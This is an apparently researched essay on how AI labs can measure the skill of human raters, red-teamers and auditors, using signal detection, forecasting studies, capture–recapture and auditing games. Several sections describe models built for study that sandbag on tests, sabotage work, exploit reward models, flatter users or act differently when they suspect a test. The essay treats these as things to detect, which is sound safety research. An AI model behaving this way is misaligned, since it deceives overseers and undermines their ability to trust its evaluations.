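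### "Unsure" answers and changes of mind

Evaluators sometimes can't decide, and the way a lab counts these answers can change the result considerably. Suppose that on a similar test the evaluator says "unsure" about 8 of the 50 failures and 8 of the 50 sound answers. She flags 36 of the remaining 42 failures and 3 of the remaining 42 sound answers:

| How the lab counts "unsure" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
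|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 86% | 7% |
| As a flag | 88% | 22% |
| As a pass | 72% | 6% |

All three methods have precedents or plausible uses. *Socially fluent AI*, in which people judged whether their online teammates were human or AI, reported "Not sure" answers separately and left them out of d′. *Real-World Diagnostic Accuracy of the On-Site Cytopathology Advance Report (OSCAR) Procedure*, a study of rapid cell tests at a breast clinic, left out samples too poor to diagnose but counted "suspicious" results as cancer. Leaving answers out is risky when testing an evaluator, because she can improve her score by avoiding hard cases. The lab should at least report how many cases she answered.

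It makes most sense to score "unsure" by what would happen at work. It counts as a flag if a colleague would review the case, and as a pass if the answer would go out to users. The lab can also give "unsure" its own score. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "unsure" 0.7, the evaluator does best by answering only when she is at least 70% confident. Asking for a probability avoids the problem, provided nobody converts "unsure" to 50%, which is a serious warning if only 1% of cases are bad.

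Repeating some items shows whether an evaluator's answers are consistent. The repeats should be far enough apart that she doesn't remember them, perhaps with names and other details changed. They can also reveal why she misses failures. Suppose she catches 80% of them. If her misses are random lapses, her two answers will differ on about 32% of the failures (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), but if she always misses the same ones, her answers will never differ. A second reading would catch some of the random misses, though it would also add false alarms. Catching the failures she always misses requires a different evaluator.

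Kim and colleagues measured consistency in AI models by running the same test six times with different example images. On average, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. One model, Gemma 4 31B, changed its answer on 29% of the portraits even though its overall score stayed almost constant. A steady overall score can therefore hide inconsistent judgments, and this could also be true of a human evaluator's score.

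### Scoring without ground truth

Labs often have many judgments but few known answers, so they may measure how well evaluators agree with each other. Raw agreement is misleading for the same reason as percent correct, since two people who never flag anything agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

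Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, depends on how common bad cases are. If two evaluators each caught 80% of bad cases and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones, and their mistakes were independent, their kappa would be about 0.49 when half the cases were bad and about 0.20 when 5% were. A lab could wrongly conclude from the lower value that the evaluators were much less skilled.

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates from patterns of agreement among raters. It can start by treating the majority vote as the truth and calculating each rater's hit and false-alarm rates against it. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each case is a failure, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. It re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

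Combining labels using raters' error rates and the base rate of failures can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose three raters all have 80% hits and 10% false alarms, and 5% of cases are failures. If two raters flag a case and one passes it, the chance that it is a failure is only about 43%. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each rater's error rates, recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote.

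*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that, without other information, the method needs at least three raters who do better than guessing. With two raters, there are five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each rater), but the four possible answer patterns give only three independent figures. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent figures.

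The Dawid–Skene method also requires raters' mistakes to be independent of one another, given the true answer. Suppose 20 transcripts contain subtle flattery that the evaluator notices and all her colleagues miss. Scoring by simple agreement would make her look like the worst of the group, and Dawid–Skene would probably treat the transcripts as sound and count her 20 correct flags as false alarms. Three raters who all distrust long answers would make the same mistakes, and their agreement would make them appear reliable.

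The method also handles legitimate disagreement poorly. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that it assumes a single true answer for each item, which may not exist when people rate the safety of chatbot conversations. One extension in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) allows some items to be harder than others but keeps that assumption.

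Including some items with known answers helps a lab score evaluators. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labeled video clips, researchers fixed the answers for a trusted set of items and used each person's errors on that set as a starting estimate of their reliability. They had no such record for their in-house experts, so they set the method to trust those experts from the start. A lab testing whether an evaluator deserves special trust can't do that, because it would be assuming the answer. The known items also have to include the kind of failure that the evaluator's colleagues miss, or the lab will still count her best catches as errors.

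### How researchers find skilled forecasters early

Research on forecasting offers the best evidence on which of these measures predict later performance. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a U.S. government forecasting tournament that began in 2011, identified "superforecasters" by choosing the top 2% after a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, looked for quicker ways. They randomly divided the questions that each of 515 forecasters had answered into two halves and checked which measures from one half predicted accuracy on the other. They also looked at personal traits:

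| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Calibration | 0.36 |
| Updating forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was the best predictor of future accuracy, though the correlation from one season to the next was only about 0.45. Discrimination, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, predicted accuracy better than calibration did, because most forecasters were fairly well calibrated. Degrees and self-assessment did not help predict accuracy, so labs that choose evaluators by their resumes may choose poorly.

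Tests can also be much shorter than a season. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes an hour and explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. The top 20% of test-takers were about as accurate as known superforecasters. But a third of the superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile, so a lab that used such a test as its only filter would reject some very good people.

Written reasoning is another early clue. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check more than 55,000 forecasts for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. The resulting scores correlated at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy and were better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best. Human ratings of the explanations were less informative. Raters strongly favored long explanations,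 although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. A lab that judges auditors by how thorough their reports seem could make the same mistake.

Forecasters can be scored on their closeness to the crowd before anyone knows the outcome. Simulations in *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* show that the crowd's forecast can even be a less noisy standard than the outcome, since an unlikely event sometimes happens and makes a sensible forecast look bad. But Atanasov and Himmelstein caution that this measure may overlook accurate people with unusual views. An evaluator who claims to notice what others miss is one of these people if she is right. The lab can also often determine whether an AI's answer contained a failure, so it has less need of the crowd as a substitute.

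The contribution score in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, which rates people by how much they improve the group's accuracy, may be a better measure for her. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events, weighting forecasts by contribution worked better than weighting them by individual accuracy. A lab could similarly score a panel of raters on known cases with and without the evaluator. If she catches the same failures as everyone else, the panel's results will hardly change, even if her own d′ is high.

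## Testing red-teamers and auditors who search for failures

All the scores in the last section need a fixed set of cases, which red-teamers and auditors usually don't have. A lab gives them a model, some tools and a deadline, and they decide where to look. The lab needs much more evidence about the searcher to rely on a report of no failures than on a report of one.

### Checking a reported failure

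A lab can check a reported failure by reproducing it, regardless of who found it. At the 2024 DEF CON hacking convention, contestants looked for flaws that an open language model's published documentation didn't cover. One contestant, whose account CSET published, submitted eight prompts that drew false legal information from the model, such as summaries of laws that do not exist. The judges saw promise in the report but asked for 20 prompts. The contestant supplied them and won the prize for best single submission, and a warning about professional advice was added to the documentation. Partway through the contest, the organizers began requiring entries in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean.

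Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a checker has to rerun it enough times to reproduce a reported failure. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, a checker who reruns the prompt 20 times has a 36% chance of missing it (0.95²⁰). The number of attempts the finder made also matters, because someone can find a real failure through persistence rather than skill. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, someone who tries an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A report should therefore state how many times the finder ran the prompt and how many of those runs failed.

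Rerunning a prompt can confirm what the model did, but not the auditor's interpretation of it. Suppose an auditor says that a model is sabotaging its users and shows a transcript in which the model deletes an important file. The model could have deleted the file by mistake, so the lab would have to give the same task to comparable models that nobody suspects of sabotage and see whether they delete files as often.

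### What "nothing found" is worth

Nobody can rerun a failure that the auditor didn't find, so a report of "nothing found" is only as good as her proven hit rate, which here means the share of flawed models in which she finds the flaw. Suppose 20% of the models that a lab sends her have a serious hidden flaw, and she wrongly raises the alarm about 10% of sound models:

| Auditor's hit rate | Chance of a hidden flaw after she finds nothing |
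|---|---|
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 3% |

If her hit rate is 20%, the lab has learned almost nothing from her search. The lab doesn't know which row applies unless someone has measured her hit rate.

Showing that an auditor has a high hit rate requires testing her on many flawed models. An auditor who finds the flaw in 10 out of 10 models has shown only that her hit rate is probably above 74%. To show with 95% confidence that it is above 90%, she would need to succeed 29 times in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

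Even a long search can miss rare failures. If a red-teamer holds 300 conversations with a model and sees no failure, she can rule out a failure rate much above 1% in conversations of that kind. But a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations would pass her test 97% of the time, and with a million conversations a day it would fail about 100 times daily. She also learns little about kinds of conversation she didn't try. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that red-teaming has missed various faults, and that some harms arise only once a system is in wide use.

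An auditor can make a null result more informative by also reporting how well she detects known flaws. If she says only that she spent 30 hours with access to the training data and found nothing, the result is hard to interpret. It means much more if she can add that, with the same time and access, she found 24 of 30 planted flaws of the same kind.

### Measuring skill at searching

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six measures for red-teaming software that would suit people equally well. They are confirmed distinct failures per unit of time, the range of categories covered, severity, the share of false reports, how reliably the failures recur, and how much they differ from known ones. These can give very different impressions of the same people. Suppose two red-teamers each spend ten hours on the same model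 with the same tools, alongside several colleagues:

| | Red-teamer A | Red-teamer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 12 |
| Reports that others could reproduce | 30 | 10 |
| Distinct failures | 8 | 7 |
| Serious failures | 1 | 4 |
| Failures that nobody else found | 0 | 3 |

Searcher A submitted more than three times as many reports as searcher B, but most were variations on the same few failures. B is probably the better searcher, and only B has shown any evidence of spotting failures that others miss.

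The lab has to decide beforehand what counts as a distinct failure. One workable rule is to treat two reports as one failure if the same fix would remove both. The person who grades severity shouldn't know who submitted which report. To judge novelty, the lab can make a list of known failures and run its automated checks before anyone starts. The red-teamers should work at the same time without sharing results, or whoever starts first will get credit for all the failures that are easy to find.

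Incentives also affect these numbers. Weidinger and colleagues warn that red-teamers tend to drift toward familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewarding easily identified harms can strengthen this tendency. Someone paid per failure has little reason to spend a day looking for a subtle one.

The length of the test matters too. Stanford AIMS Lab compares 50 red-teamers who each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single type. Both plans take 50 hours, but the first covers more types of attack and the second finds failures that are harder to find. A red-teamer who does poorly in an hour could be excellent over ten. The number of failures found per hour also tends to fall as the easy ones run out, so a lab shouldn't compare rates from searches of different lengths.

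A searcher may find many real failures only because they have a low threshold for reporting one. In one study, thirty web developers reviewed a small application with seven known security flaws, and none of them found all seven. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. A test of searching therefore needs to include some sound models, so that searchers can lose points for reporting problems that aren't there.

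### Estimating how many failures remain

When two people search the same model separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one confirms 20 distinct failures, the other confirms 15, and 6 are on both lists. The first person found 6 of the second person's 15 failures, or 40%. If she also found 40% of all the failures in the model, then her 20 failures imply a total of 50:

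estimated total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 failures, so about 21 remain undiscovered. The same reasoning gives the second person a hit rate of 6 out of 20, or 30%.

Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of animals in the wild. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count the marked animals in the next catch. With small numbers, luck can change the estimate a lot. If the two red-teamers had found 5 failures in common, the estimate would be 60, and if they had found 7, it would be 43.

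A bigger problem is that the formula assumes independence, meaning that a failure one person finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the other person. In practice, some failures are easier for everyone. Suppose the model really has 100 failures, 20 easy and 80 hard:

| | Total | First person finds | Second person finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 12 | 9 | 5.4 |
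| Hard | 80 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 15 | 6 |

The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the formula again gives 50. That is only half the true number of failures, because the easy ones produce nearly all the overlap.

The estimate can also be far too high. This happens when one person concentrates on privacy and the other on medical advice, because their lists will hardly overlap. False reports inflate the estimate too, since two people seldom invent the same failure.

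Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions of the method on real inspections, in which software professionals at NASA searched requirements documents whose defect counts the researchers already knew. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find had typical errors of 5% to 16%. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, got better results for pairs by allowing the two people to differ in ability. But they used simulations, in which the method worked well when its assumptions held, and nobody can guarantee that those assumptions hold in a real search.

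Deciding whether two failures are the same is also difficult. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) notes that "vulnerability" can mean a flaw in a product, one installed copy of that flaw, or a whole category of flaws. AI failures have the same ambiguity. If one red-teamer reports flattery about business plans and the other reports flattery about poems, a scorer could count one shared failure or two separate ones. If the scorer had counted 10 matches between the lists instead of 6, the estimated total would have dropped from 50 to 30.

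Spring goes further and argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities in modern software is essentially unlimited. If that is also true of AI models, no search can reveal a true total. An estimate of 50 would still help gauge how many failures similar people can find with the same tools. If two people searched the same areas separately, the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum.

Like agreement scores, the overlap between two searchers' findings can make someone who sees what others miss look unskilled. If she finds 15 failures and only 2 of them are among the 20 her colleague found, her estimated hit rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%, even if others can reproduce the 13 he missed.

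### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden trait and another team, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. The right answer is therefore known, as it isn't in an ordinary search for failures. In the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the reward models used to score its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others also had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Three successes out of four are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 95%.

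A later game included harmless models as well. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could spot models that hide their abilities during tests, which is known as sandbagging. After a practice game with five simple models, the auditors received five harder ones. They had 160 person-hours to examine these, then another 80 in which they could also train the models. To be counted as correct, they had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a model that did it and at 50% or less for a harmless one:

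| Model | Truth | Auditors' estimate | Estimate after training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one model correctly at first and two by the end. After the initial phase, they said they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Their estimates give Brier scores of about 0.63 at first and 0.45 by the end, while someone who said 50% every time would have scored a better 0.25. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities, so these scores may make the auditors' judgment look worse than it was.

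Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single team of auditors are too few to establish detection rates, so their study doesn't show that auditors catch half of all sandbagging models. The team also changed between the practice game and the final one, and only one person was an auditor in both.

AuditBench, released in February 2026, replaces human auditors with an AI agent, which allows many more investigations. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only converse with the models, and 58% of the time with the best tool, which used a second AI model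 to generate many varied prompts.

Ten guesses are generous, since a real auditor who listed ten possible problems would leave the lab with a lot to check. AuditBench can compare hit rates, but it doesn't show how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model, because every model in the set has something wrong with it.

### Separating the person from the tools

A win in an auditing game shows that a team's members, tools and access were together good enough for that model, but it doesn't show that any one member is exceptional. In the 2025 game, access may explain the result better than talent, since the team that failed had much less access. In the sandbagging game, the same people did better on the same models once they could train them, though they also had 80 more person-hours. They ran out of time before training Yew, and later analysis suggested that training it would probably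 have cleared it of sandbagging.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, came closer to isolating what a person adds. Three of their five models sabotaged the work they did for Anthropic and made no particular effort to hide it. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading individual transcripts that the agent had rated most concerning.

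This is good evidence that the audit needed a person, but weaker evidence that this auditor has special skill. Someone guessing at random would classify all five models correctly once in 32 attempts, or once in 10 if they knew that three were saboteurs. Nobody else examined the same transcripts, so a typical colleague might have done just as well.

To find out, a lab can rotate people across models and tools. Here is a plan for four auditors, in which "internals" means tools for inspecting a model's internal activity:

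| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | Chat only | Internals | Training data | Both |
| Auditor B | Internals | Both | Chat only | Training data |
| Auditor C | Training data | Chat only | Both | Internals |
| Auditor D | Both | Training data | Internals | Chat only |

Each auditor sees every model once and uses every set of tools once. A difficult model or a weak set of tools therefore affects all four auditors, and the lab can compare their averages fairly. It can also average each column to see which models were hardest, and each set of tools to see which helped most. The auditors must not talk to one another until everyone has finished, and the order should vary so that practice doesn't favor one set of tools.

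But four results per person are far too few. Each auditor would have to examine about 40 flawed models, or ten rounds of this plan with new models each time, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one who finds 70% of flaws and one who finds 40%. That would take each person about 16 hours at the pace of the saboteur audit, where an agent had done the groundwork, and almost 1,300 hours at the initial pace of the sandbagging game. The test would also need models without flaws. A lab could probably run such a test for short audits of fairly simple flaws, but not for month-long investigations.

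Repeating the plan would also show whether someone is good only with certain tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful information doesn't always help an investigator. When their agent could read summaries of automated tests, it identified models that give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But its successes at identifying models with a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. It tended to pursue ideas from the summaries and explored less on its own. Human auditors might react the same way, some more than others.

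If the auditor normally works in a team, the lab can measure her contribution as it would a rater's contribution to a panel, by having a colleague take her place for a random half of the models. The difference in the team's results includes the effect of any help she gives others in using their tools.

An automated agent could measure beforehand how hard each model is to audit. The chat-only agent detected one AuditBench model's skepticism of AI regulation in just 1 of 16 attempts. An auditor who finds flaws like that one deserves more credit than someone who finds flaws the agent catches every time. But the lab shouldn't test people on the public models, because anyone can look up the 14 behaviors.

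### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Programmers have long planted bugs in software to measure how thoroughly testers search it. Briand and colleagues trace the idea to a researcher named Mills, who assumed that testers who found 80% of the planted bugs had also found 80% of the real ones. If a tester found 8 of 10 planted bugs and 12 real ones, the estimate would be 15 real bugs in total, with 3 still undiscovered. Critics objected that planted bugs were much easier to find. If the tester had found only 40% of the real bugs, there would be 30 in total, with 18 still undiscovered.

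AI researchers share this worry. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model narrowly on one behavior changes a small, recognizable part of it, while a naturally arising problem might be more spread out. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, also warns that models trained this way may be far easier to audit than naturally misaligned ones.

But planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that the team preparing the models trained them specifically to fool the auditors, and that a model that began sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch because, for instance, it might reason openly about what it was doing. A hit rate from a game could therefore be too high or too low, and without natural examples a lab can't tell which.

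How researchers plant a behavior strongly affects how often auditors find it. AuditBench used four training recipes for each of its 14 behaviors. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest recipe and 22.2% with the hardest. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the 2025 game on a different base model. Two questioning techniques had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original, but they almost never worked on the copy. An auditor who had mastered those techniques would have looked much less skilled on the copy, although both models had the same hidden objective.

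A lab should therefore plant each kind of flaw in several ways and report the results separately. It can also collect natural examples. When developers find and fix a flaw in an unreleased model, they can keep the flawed version and give it to auditors who haven't heard about the problem. There won't be many such models, but even a dozen would give some idea of whether people who do well on planted flaws also do well on natural ones.

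Auditing games also differ from real audits in that players usually know there is something to find, and they may get help finding it. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), auditors compared pairs of models, one of which had a planted flaw, and they generally needed hints when auditing language models. In one round, the flaw was claiming that incurable diseases could be cured. The flawed model's makers suggested asking for stories about a person with cancer. The auditors noticed that one model tended to write happy endings, but they still didn't work out what was wrong. A real auditor gets no such hint and may stop early because the model seems fine. Telling auditors that some models are sound, but not how many, makes a game more realistic in this respect.

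The model being audited may also recognize an artificial setting. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily automated coding audits could be distinguished from real use. Giving the auditing agent real instructions, tools and code raised the realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated on their tasks about as often as before, so the added realism did not reveal much hidden misbehavior in this case. Realism might matter more for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

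### Human auditors and automated agents

Agents have a big practical advantage over people as research subjects because they can repeat an investigation with no memory of the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents play the game that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were key to winning.

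Three of four human teams had succeeded, but four teams are too few to rule out a true human success rate as low as 42%. The researchers had also used the same game while developing their agents, which may have inflated the agents' results. Bricken and colleagues built another agent for broad audits. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but people still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

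People and agents seem to fail in different ways. In the saboteur audit, the agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of transcripts. The harmless models in that game also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human auditor was good at deciding which evidence mattered, but he could never have produced 2,100 transcripts himself.

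Most of these comparisons are old. Taylor and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that people were still the best at detection. The agent in AuditBench used a small model, and much stronger ones have appeared since. People still have a role in practice. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic researchers were reviewing transcripts from automated audits by hand, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual red-teaming as critical for discovering new kinds of attack. But these are reports of how people work, and none of the games above gave human auditors and the strongest current agents the same models, tools and time. An auditor who claims to find what agents miss should have to show this against a current agent.

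Agents also make it easier to compare auditors. A lab can save the transcripts from one automated audit and give them to a dozen auditors, each with two hours to decide which models are flawed. Because all the auditors would have the same evidence, one who spotted a saboteur that the other eleven missed could not have done so through better tools or a luckier search. This comparison leaves out the skill of thinking up new tests, which the lab would have to measure separately.

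## Checking evaluators during ordinary work

An evaluator taking a blind test knows she is being tested, so she probably reads more carefully than usual and expects to find something wrong. In ordinary work, she may read hundreds of transcripts with hardly a failure among them, and a newer model may have written them. Her test score shows her ability, but a lab needs other evidence of how well she usually performs.

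Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 national study that gave forensic laboratories some samples announced as tests and others disguised as routine work. Misses and false alarms were both more frequent on the disguised samples. Tests that use text have similar problems. Participants in *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of how people recognize phishing emails, had advantages that people reading their own email lack. The study acknowledges that half of its emails were fraudulent, that participants knew its topic, and that they had no time limit.

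### What happens when failures are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. According to Kunar, people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and want more evidence before they report one.

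Professionals are susceptible too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. They missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

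Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because a clinic differs from a laboratory in other ways. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which suggests a stricter threshold in the clinic. But d′, the measure of discrimination, was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. With only 50 cancers, the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

How often each kind of target appears also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a rater who regularly sees invented citations could stay alert to them but overlook a kind of deception that turns up twice a year.

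*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of this research, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

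This suggests that d′ from an announced test is a safer guide to ordinary work than the hit rate. For instance, if the rarity of failures led the evaluator in the scoring example to adopt the strict threshold, her hit rate would fall from 80% to 42% but her d′ would stay the same.

Telling people after every case whether they were right made the threshold shift larger. Caruso and colleagues think this is because almost every message confirms that a case was sound, so people learn not to expect failures. Without feedback, the shift disappeared in some studies. It can even reverse when people sort items into categories one at a time, with people counting milder examples as bad once clear ones become scarce. Reading transcripts for flattery has something in common with both searching and sorting, so a lab can't assume that its raters will miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare.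 They might instead start flagging ordinary politeness.

### Adding targets to keep people alert

People miss targets more often when targets are rare, so one possible remedy is to add more of them. Many countries require a version of this at airports. Software projects a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test.

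*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

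In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained one letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, rather than inspecting more of each display. They seem to have improved mainly because they believed this letter was common, since feedback did not account for the improvement. Similarly, if a lab plants only examples of flattery, its raters may get better at catching flattery but not other failures.

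Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result with added targets, which they called catch trials. They compared a catch-trial protocol with the double screening used in the Australian state of Victoria, where two people read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. With catch trials, only one person first read each image, and the time saved went into extra images that always contained a target, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with fuzzy disks that imitated tumors, people found more targets with catch trials than under double screening, but false alarms almost tripled, and the ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

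The difference between these results may come from the targets. A T is easy to recognize once someone looks at it, so most of the gain comes from looking in the right place. A fuzzy disk is ambiguous even when someone looks straight at it, and a person who expects more disks will also report more that aren't there. Subtle misbehavior by an AI model is probably more like the fuzzy disk. A lab can therefore more safely use planted failures to measure its raters than to improve their judgment.

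### Houston's secret test cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has mixed secret test cases into its ordinary work since 2015. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes it as an exemplary laboratory that grew out of a notorious failure of justice. A separate quality division invents a suspect, an address and an offense, prepares the evidence, and sends it in through the police property room. Real officers let the division submit requests in their names. The center aims for tests to make up about 5% of each section's monthly caseload.

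By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 cases and the analysts had completed 901, all satisfactorily. They recognized 51 as tests, or about 6%. These figures cover fields ranging from blood alcohol to mobile phones. The results for fingerprints and firearms show how much the success rate depends on what counts as satisfactory.

*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports on 376 fingerprints in 144 secret test cases. The examiners made no false positive errors. That is reassuring, but even if every print had offered a separate chance to make one, 376 prints could only rule out a rate above about 0.8%. Other errors did occur. When the database contained the person who had left a print, only 41.7% of searches produced a candidate list that included that person. Some of those failures were due to the search software and to poor prints.

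The firearms examiners decided whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, found no unsatisfactory result in 51 cases:

| Truth | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 | 386 |
| Different guns | 37 | 106 | 0 | 143 |
| Unsuitable for comparison | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
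| All | 333 | 225 | 0 | 558 |

The study reports that 40.3% of comparisons with a true match or non-match were inconclusive (225 of 558), but that total includes 29 unsuitable items. Without them, the rate was 42.5% (225 of 529). The rate was 31% for items from the same gun and 74% for items from different guns.

The center counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if it is technically sound. Neuman and colleagues defend this by saying that some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to judge, and that the center had deliberately chosen difficult items. That is reasonable, and guessing would be worse. But an examiner could avoid all wrong identifications by answering "inconclusive" every time, and raters who suspect that some transcripts are tests could do the same by answering "unsure".

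Two examiners also had to agree on each firearms result, so the program tested the center's procedures more than any individual examiner. A lab that wants to assess one rater must record her answer before a colleague sees the case.

Secret test cases can also reveal problems in the wider procedure. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprinting, so the center added another check. An AI lab might use such cases to discover that its raters correctly flag a serious failure but the flag never reaches anyone who can act on it.

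### Planting failures among real transcripts

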